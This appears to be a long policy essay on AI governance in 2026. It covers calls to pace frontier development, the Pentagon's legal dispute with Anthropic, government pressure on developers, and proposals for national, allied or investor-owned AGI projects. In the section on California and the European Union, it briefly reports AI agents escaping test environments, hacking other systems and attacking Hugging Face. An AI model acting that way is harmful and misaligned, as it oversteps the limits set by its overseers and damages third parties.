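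- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

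The last principle would require a government to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, which Anthropic said in February it had found hard to establish even for its own models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes instead capping the compute that companies can spend on AI research. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei is open to such caps but prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making their technology safer. Caps, like Hibbard's limit on computing speed, seem easier to enforce. But they give developers no extra reason to work on safety, because they apply equally to careful and careless companies.

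Anthropic also announced steps of its own. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei describes these voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

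### Who agreed and who objected

Parekh reports that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the September essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, and then "Washington called it a hoax". Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits came out on the same day as Part 2. It is easy to support a slowdown that has not started, so the companies' support is better evidence of what they would accept from a regulator than of what they would do without one.

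Some of Anthropic's natural allies have turned against it. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026, and that some accused it of pushing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. More than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that some employees have come to believe humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, though Amodei rejects the idea that people should surrender free will to AI.

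Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of "regulatory capture", meaning that it seeks rules that suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company near the front gains if the law makes everyone slow down together. Amodei himself writes that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a company that only wanted to protect its position would probably not ask for stricter state laws, continued liability and a government power to block its own training runs, and the proposals could be right even if they do serve Anthropic's interests.

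Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but the reason is unclear. Investors may have liked the caution or expected rules that favour large companies. Nolan also reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The rise at least shows that a short delay need not frighten shareholders.

Other critics think Anthropic is offering too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before nobody can stop the process. Waiting 14 days each time would delay the process by 84 days. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. In a recent debate over whether developers should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", Häggström, Mowshowitz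 and Vitalik Buterin were in favour, and Scott Alexander was against.

### Has anyone slowed down?

OpenAI paused some training in July and again in September, and Anthropic began delaying some of its own work in November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei told readers a six-week delay is "very substantial", because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

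A delay to one training run slows progress much less than its length suggests, because researchers keep working in the meantime. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. It expects more from the waiting periods:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
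|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continues throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days, by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median results from a forecasting model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. METR's estimate came only weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Whatever the exact numbers, a company that has doubled its pace and then postponed one step by six weeks is probably still moving faster than it was a year ago. As of early December 2026, there is no good evidence that the field as a whole has slowed.

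### Can a project slow down only if everyone does?

Taken literally, the claim that a careful project cannot keep up with its rivals is false. OpenAI paused in July without waiting for Anthropic, which announced in August that it did not need to pause. Anthropic delayed its own training in November, before any law or agreement required it to. Both companies remained among the leaders.

More accurately, the race model suggests that a leading project can slow down alone by about as much as its lead. It can slow down by more if its rivals also fear a disaster, because they will not take every risk to overtake it. In the model, the leader can adopt twice as much safety with enmity of 0.5 as with enmity of 1. Anthropic follows similar logic in its policy, where it promises to delay only while it has a significant lead.

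Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could make a big difference, but says that American developers are usually only a few months apart. The leading developer could therefore take an extra six weeks without losing its lead, but not an extra year. A two-year delay would also be longer than the American lead over China, so Lifland thinks that an agreement between states is probably necessary. Lifland would still have companies stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume, slowly, only if negotiations fail.

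A project could also stop for a year without anyone else's consent. Anthropic probably has enough cash to survive this, but it might never catch up. That would be a failure if its purpose requires it to be at the frontier. Anthropic believes it does, because a company that falls behind has less influence over the others. But a project that accepts this argument without limits will always have a reason to continue, because however dangerous the race becomes, it can say the world is safer with itself in the lead. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would convince it, and its leaders would have to make that judgement while their rivals kept going.

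## Can a private project keep its own rules when the government objects?

Even if rivals don't tempt a project to drop its rules, a government can order it to. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift two limits on how the US military could use Claude. In June the US Commerce Department pushed in the opposite direction and made the company withdraw its two most advanced models.

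### What the government can do

| Lever | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The government offers or withholds business and sets the terms | In January 2026 the Pentagon began requiring "any lawful use" in its AI contracts |
| Procurement blacklist | Officials exclude a supplier as a security risk, and contractors must remove its products from the work covered | The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026 |
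| Export controls | The Commerce Department restricts the supply of technology to foreigners | Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 |
| Defense Production Act | The president can make firms accept defence orders and fill them first | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026 |
| Secrecy orders | The Patent Office forbids an inventor to disclose an invention | George Davida's encryption device, 1978 |

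A government puts little pressure on a rich company by threatening to cancel a contract. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, little more than the company took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

A blacklist is stronger because it also reaches a company's other customers. The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic. The older one, section 3252 of the military code, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must consult officials, state in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and notify Congress, but need not hear the company's case first. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines risk more widely, to include anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation.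 Companies can challenge a decision under the 2018 law only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to fight two cases.

Export controls can affect nearly everything a developer sells, because people anywhere can use a model over the internet and the rules can cover foreigners inside the United States. Secrecy orders matter less because they work through the patent system, and a developer that keeps its methods as trade secrets submits little to the Patent Office.

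It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act of 1950 would let the government demand a model without its maker's restrictions, because making a firm fill an order sooner is different from making it sell a product it does not offer.

### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Nobody at the Pentagon called those terms a security risk at the time.

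In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

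Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

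Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge*.

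Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary, had just described Anthropic as a "hostile party" in the memo justifying it. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the label under section 3252. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

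The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other label. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, but thought "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

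Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused section 3252. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and parts of its case against some agencies. Much of Lin's evidence came from the government. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Michael also warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. The government later dropped that argument, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

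In September Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because Lin had no authority over the label imposed under the 2018 law. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that label by two votes to one.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. Under the 2018 law, a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The company cannot switch off a deployed model, but it shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. The judges agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but they thought the Pentagon had acted because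 the company refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252 | The 2018 supply chain act |
| Bad intent needed? | Yes | No |
| First ruling | Label blocked, 26 March | Suspension refused, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Anthropic won, 27 August | Pentagon won 2–1, 25 September |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

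The different definitions explain much of this conflict, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with how Lin read the narrower law. But the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit has a point, since Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term and he might have dropped the matter if Amodei had signed. But Lin better explains what followed, because a disagreement about terms is hardly a reason to go beyond canceling a contract and forbid every military contractor to buy anything from Anthropic.

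On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it complained that an American company got "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Reporters expected the government to appeal against Lin's August ruling in San Francisco. The government's earlier appeal against her injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

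### Should a company set limits on a war?

There is a case for the Pentagon apart from Hegseth's insults. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must make decisions about war. A supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

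This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and someone who shares his fear of autonomous weapons may still want Congress to write the limits. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit, which no commander could plan around. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

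The argument justifies buying from another company, which Lin said the Pentagon could do and Anthropic had offered to help with. The D.C. Circuit thought this was not enough because contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the military, and it accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break". That is a fair reason to remove Claude from military systems, but not to cut Anthropic off from contractors' civilian work, as Hegseth tried to do. The Justice Department did not fully defend that attempt. It told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

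The D.C. Circuit's ruling could matter well beyond this dispute because the majority treated Anthropic's training of Claude as a way to deny the Pentagon a function, whatever the company's motives. Every developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests does something similar, and a Friendly AI's limits would come almost entirely from its training. On a broad reading of the ruling, a government could therefore treat an AI's friendliness as a risk.

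Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being blacklisted. The computer industry association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce contractors.

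Congress could settle the point. A defence bill under discussion in July would have barred the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### The June withdrawal and the "voluntary framework"

In June 2026 the government tried to restrain developers instead. Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's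 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

The label "voluntary" means little if a company that declines could lose its best products overnight. Courts are also a poor remedy against an order this short. The whole withdrawal lasted 19 days, and even when Lin acted quickly in March, her injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued.

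Someone who wants AI to slow down might welcome a government that can stop a release, and Amodei himself has since asked for a law granting that power. But a law would specify what a developer must prove and allow it to appeal. Under the current framework, a company cannot easily tell whether officials are acting on a danger, a grudge or a rival's complaint. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

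### California and the European Union

Other authorities object that the companies' rules are too weak. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot". The suit could make developers more careful, but also less willing to describe their failures so openly.

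The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the European Union's AI Act exempts this kind of testing as research.

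Since August the Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, roughly what the company spent every four days that year, and losing access to the European market would hurt it far more.

A global company may therefore face incompatible demands. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on Claude, while California and the European Commission want to know why developers did not restrict their systems more. A project can more easily defend a rule against one government if another requires it, though European law is unlikely to help Anthropic in a dispute with the American military.

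### Developers lobby too

Developers also try to shape the rules that bind them. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

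Six weeks later, Amodei's public proposals gave both the federal government and the states more power than this draft did. The critics may have changed Anthropic's mind, or its public proposals may have been bolder than its private requests. A more sympathetic explanation for the weaker draft is that officials had blacklisted Anthropic in March and forced it to withdraw its models in June, so it had good reason to want a judge involved before the government could block anything.

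The companies and their leaders also spend money on elections. In February 2026, during its negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. A rival group, Leading the Future, opposes much of the regulation that Anthropic supports. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future was starting with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

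This spending gives developers some protection against a hostile government, but it can also create enemies. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because it did not support Trump and did support regulation. If he was right, political activity helped cause the dispute. Such activity also weakens a project's claim to be acting for everyone, because a party that wins power may see the project as belonging to the other side.

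### What protected Anthropic

Anthropic kept both of its limits, even though it told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Accepting that risk is better evidence than a training pause of a few weeks that a project can put its purpose first. But the loss remained mostly a threat, because the injunction came within a month and the government obeyed it.

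The courts therefore helped the company a lot but did much less to preserve its two limits. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or technically prevent a forbidden use, so the limits were only promises in a contract. The Pentagon could also find a supplier with different terms. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", but Amodei called it "safety theater" in the same memo. A private project can refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it can rarely stop a government from doing it with another developer's model.

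Anthropic's customers made it both vulnerable to government pressure and able to resist it. After the blacklisting, more than 100 businesses contacted the company in "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to another model. But most of Anthropic's revenue did not depend on the military, so it could afford to say no. A project that relied on defence contracts could not have held out for long. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting it in Washington, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, although their employers had more to gain from its exclusion.

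The government's need for Claude may have protected Anthropic as much as the law did. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its blacklist in court, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding security flaws. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using the model. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. It also suggests that a leading developer can defy one department while others want its product.

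That protection may not last as models improve. Hibbard predicted that the government would take over a project that was about to succeed, though so far American officials have used less drastic methods. But the more a government needs a model, the less willing it will be to accept its maker's refusal. Hegseth's alternative to blacklisting Anthropic was to force it to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, and no court has decided whether that would have been legal.

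## Would a project run by one government or by several last longer?

A government could run the project itself to avoid the risk that officials would blacklist a private developer or make it withdraw a model overnight. The project would have no investors to satisfy and no government contract to lose, but it would depend on voters, annual budgets and what other governments will tolerate.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

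In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the top one was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted America to acquire AGI first, and the quoted wording includes no condition about safety or who else should benefit. Axios (2025) noted that Congress and the Trump administration had little intention of regulating the industry at the time, so the proposal suited a government that wanted to speed developers up.

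*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) tries to work out how such a project would operate. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent 12 months on the work and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, laboratory staff and constitutional lawyers. They also toured a large AI data centre with people who had attacked similar sites for a living. This approach is good for finding weaknesses but less suited to judging whether the project is wise, because so many of the interviewees work in security. Most interviewees are also anonymous, and the published version redacts many passages, so outsiders can check little of it.

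They report one operator's estimate that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre worth about $2 billion. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. A cheap fix would block the simplest version of that attack, but the supply chain has other weaknesses. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server even when it is switched off. Many electrical transformers contain Chinese parts. Several teams have studied whether existing data centres could be upgraded to resist a hostile state, and have tentatively concluded that they can't. The project would therefore need new sites, which take years to build.

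Harris and Harris asked officials from dozens of departments who should own the project. They settled on the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they spoke to, including some inside government, doubted that any department could run the work day to day. So they recommend that officials supervise while the existing companies do the building.

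Funding considerations support the same conclusion. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. Harris and Harris would let private investors keep paying for more capable models and earn returns on those that are safe to sell, while the government paid for security, control and oversight. That is probably the only affordable version of a government project, but it brings back the investors whose influence such a project was supposed to remove.

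Harris and Harris also worry that if the project succeeds, a handful of people would control the most powerful technology ever made. They take the nuclear chain of command as a starting point. Several people would have to approve major decisions, overseers would talk directly to researchers, and someone would have the power to halt development after a serious breach. They leave open how many people must approve a decision and how to remove a leader who has been compromised.

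### Seven ways to make a national project safer

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the United States should start one. Hastings-Woodhouse drew the features from semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance and from practices in fields such as nuclear regulation, aviation and car manufacturing. The paper does not give the number of interviews or say how far the experts agreed, so the list is better read as informed advice than as a consensus.

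- **Information escalation:** Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Staff can dissent without retaliation.
- **Pause protocols:** Any technical employee can stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people.
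- **Board oversight:** Civilian technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, can forbid the project to train a model or use it internally.
- **Audit and risk monitoring:** One team checks that the project follows its own rules, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe at each stage.
- **A geopolitics division:** A body separate from the builders tracks rivals and plans for crises, including a coup by people inside the project.
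- **A verification project:** Engineers develop ways to check that countries are obeying a treaty on AI, possibly through controls built into chips.
- **An automated research plan:** The board limits how much authority AI systems get over research and how much they may speed it up.

The most demanding rule requires the technical teams to convince a supermajority of the board that a model is acceptably safe before moving to the next stage. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make that case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. This bears on the third test of survival, whether a project can act on its purpose even when that sets it back. If the government had closed or absorbed every other American project, it could keep to one set of limits without worrying that a careless domestic competitor would overtake it. Anthropic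 gave that worry as its reason for withdrawing its promise to pause.

Foreign competitors would remain, though. Congress could also take away the board's powers as easily as it granted them, and it would be most tempted to do so when China seemed close. Barnett and Scher rate a US national project as low risk for misuse by outsiders, since fewer people would have access to the models, but high risk for loss of control of the AI, war and a permanent authoritarian regime.

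### Sharing the project with allies or the world

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States build frontier AI together with democratic allies and the leading Western companies. The partners would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance, building one cluster and training one model under strict safety tests. If the pilot went well, they would expand, absorb the remaining private and national projects, and eventually use the partnership to monitor agreements with adversaries.

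Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race. The national project comes first only for security, and the private one only for feasibility, where the allied project comes last. These rankings are Belfield's own judgement, offered as a contribution to a debate. The allied project's last place for feasibility matters more than a count of the rankings suggests, because its other advantages depend on someone starting it.

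Allies would bring money, energy, talent and most of the chip supply chain, including ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. Belfield still expects the US government to make the decisions. Allies could object or leave, but they couldn't take the computing clusters with them, because these would be in the United States under American guard. An ally that left could refuse to supply the next generation of chips, which would hurt the project later but would not stop a dangerous model that already existed.

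People often call a multinational AI project a "CERN for AI", but Belfield prefers to compare it with the F-35 fighter, for which allies paid different amounts and received different levels of access. Belfield puts the fighter's initial research and development at $400 billion and its lifetime costs in the trillions, and the programme became notorious for delays and overspending. It survived because a late fighter is still useful, whereas an AI project that fell several years behind might have nothing left to contribute.

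A real CERN-like laboratory would go further, with member states jointly owning and running it as a civilian body. An Intelsat-like consortium would be closer to a business. Intelsat built a global network of communications satellites. It gave member countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment in and use of the system, and paid them a return. To protect smaller members, it also had a chamber in which every country had one vote.

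### Bostrom's alternative: let everyone buy shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) argues that companies should keep building AGI but that people and governments everywhere should be able to own them. Bostrom thinks that the present system is already roughly like this, and that governments should move closer to the model, or at least not move away by nationalising the industry.

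In the most detailed example, a single "AGI Corp" in the United States sells shares to the public and to governments, pension funds and charities, including those of rival powers. Each country's holding might be capped at 20 per cent. Every share earns the same profit but carries one, ten or a thousand votes. Anyone can buy the one-vote shares. The others might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders might receive some of the thousand-vote shares. The US government could help the company buy or suppress its competitors, which would give it time for safety work. Bostrom also describes a version that keeps several companies, and he does not choose between the two versions.

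The American government would still regulate the company. It could block unsafe products and stop the development of more advanced models until they met its standards. But it would promise not to seize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. To make the promise believable, the company could spread its data centres over several countries. It could also give a group of countries cryptographic keys, so that its American data centres ran only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. If the American government broke its promise, a set share of the group, such as two-thirds, could shut those data centres down by withholding their messages.

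The argument for shared ownership is that property law is old, well tested and backed by powerful people. A politician in Paris or Beijing who owns part of the company has a reason to protect it and somewhat less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Multinational firms similarly bring in prominent local families as co-investors in countries with weak courts.

Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than a national project, and he compares the two using the Gini coefficient. This measure of inequality runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction p of people share something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of humanity, so a US project would have a coefficient of about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. Bostrom estimates a lower coefficient,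 0.90 to 0.92, for share ownership worldwide.

This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a government project must be more inclusive. But the gap is small, and the figure for shares measures wealth, not control. If founders held shares with a thousand votes each, control of AGI Corp would be far more concentrated than its profits. An American with no savings would also have a larger stake in the national project than in AGI Corp.

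Bostrom expects open investment to need much less public money than a Manhattan Project, suit the existing companies better and make a seizure of power less likely, since the company and the government could each resist the other. It would be quicker to set up than a CERN or an Intelsat because it needs no treaty. Bostrom concedes that a body owned by governments might seem a more dignified way to bring humanity into a new era, and that foreign states would prefer the United States not to tax their share of the profits. China might also agree to close its own projects in favour of a joint one but not an American company.

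Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 moved the industry towards Bostrom's model, although the founders kept just over half of the general votes. Earlier that year, the Pentagon's blacklist and the forced withdrawal of two models in June had moved it away, because they showed investors how quickly officials could damage a company. Bostrom's model needs a government that can stop an unsafe product but will not take control of the company, and in June outsiders could not clearly tell which of these the government was doing. The Pentagon, having rejected a supplier's veto, also seems unlikely to accept a foreign-controlled switch on American data centres.

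Even if open investment worked, it would protect AGI Corp's owners better than its purpose. The company could last for decades while its shareholders turned it into an ordinary, very profitable business. To prevent this, Bostrom relies on regulation, charities that buy shares and possibly a public benefit charter, though such a charter would do little to compel the directors to pursue that purpose.

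| | National project | Allied partnership | CERN-like laboratory | Intelsat-like consortium | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Taxes, probably with private investors | Several governments and companies | Member governments | Member governments, which expect a return | Mostly private investors |
| Security | Strongest, if it uses new sites | Strong, under American guard | Weak, with staff from many countries | Weak to moderate | A company's own, plus what the state requires |
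| Speed | Fast once secure sites exist | Slower, because partners must agree | Slow to set up and perhaps to run | Slow to set up | Quickest to set up |
| Who is excluded | Everyone outside one country | Adversaries and most poorer countries | Non-members | States that cannot afford to invest | People and states without money to invest |
| Risk of abuse of power | High | Lower, because allies are watching | Lower, if members share control | Moderate, since the largest investor may dominate | Moderate, depending on who holds the votes |
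| What would end it | A budget cut, sabotage or war | Allies leave, or Washington decides to go alone | Members stop paying or build their own | Rivals overtake it, or members sell it | The host government seizes it, or investors leave |

### What happened to earlier projects

The Manhattan Project shows how much a government can do when its leaders are afraid. The United States spent about $2 billion and had a working bomb within three years. As Belfield describes, the government put much of the money into an account hidden from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president, and gave the project's head, Leslie Groves, first claim on scarce materials. Only a few leaders in Congress knew that the project existed. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

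The Manhattan Project did less well at keeping its purpose. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August, despite protests from some of the scientists in the Franck Report and a petition by Leo Szilard. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the project's panel of four physicists only advised the committee in charge, and nobody had to follow its recommendations. This is why the proposed AGI board would have binding powers.

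The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails on ownership. There was no commercial market for atomic bombs in 1942, so the government could hire companies to build something that only it would buy. AI developers already have investors and, between them, more than a billion users. Belfield estimates that buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars, and expects that taking them without paying would meet fierce resistance in court and in Congress.

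Congress cancelled the **Superconducting Super Collider**, a peacetime national project, in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. It was to be the world's largest particle accelerator, in a ring 87 kilometres long under Texas. The main reason for the cancellation was the rising cost, which was estimated at about $4.4 billion when President Reagan approved the project in 1987 and more than $11 billion by 1993. The collider also had few supporters left. The Cold War was over, Congress wanted to cut the deficit, a space station was competing for the same money, and the large foreign contributions that Washington had hoped for, above all from Japan, had not arrived.

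Harris and Harris want an AI project to have "no-year" funding, which does not expire if it is unspent at the end of the year. That would protect the project from the yearly disruption of the federal budget, but not from a Congress that refused to grant more money. Bostrom notes that defence contractors protect themselves partly by placing factories in politically important districts. An AI company creates few jobs for its size and may be blamed for destroying many, so a national AI project could find it harder to build political support through jobs.

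However, a collider posed no threat and earned no money. Congress would be much slower to cancel a project that it thought China was about to match, or one that was bringing in revenue. The science also continued after the collider was cancelled. CERN built a smaller one and used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. If Congress cancelled a careful AI project, someone else would probably finish the work, perhaps less carefully.

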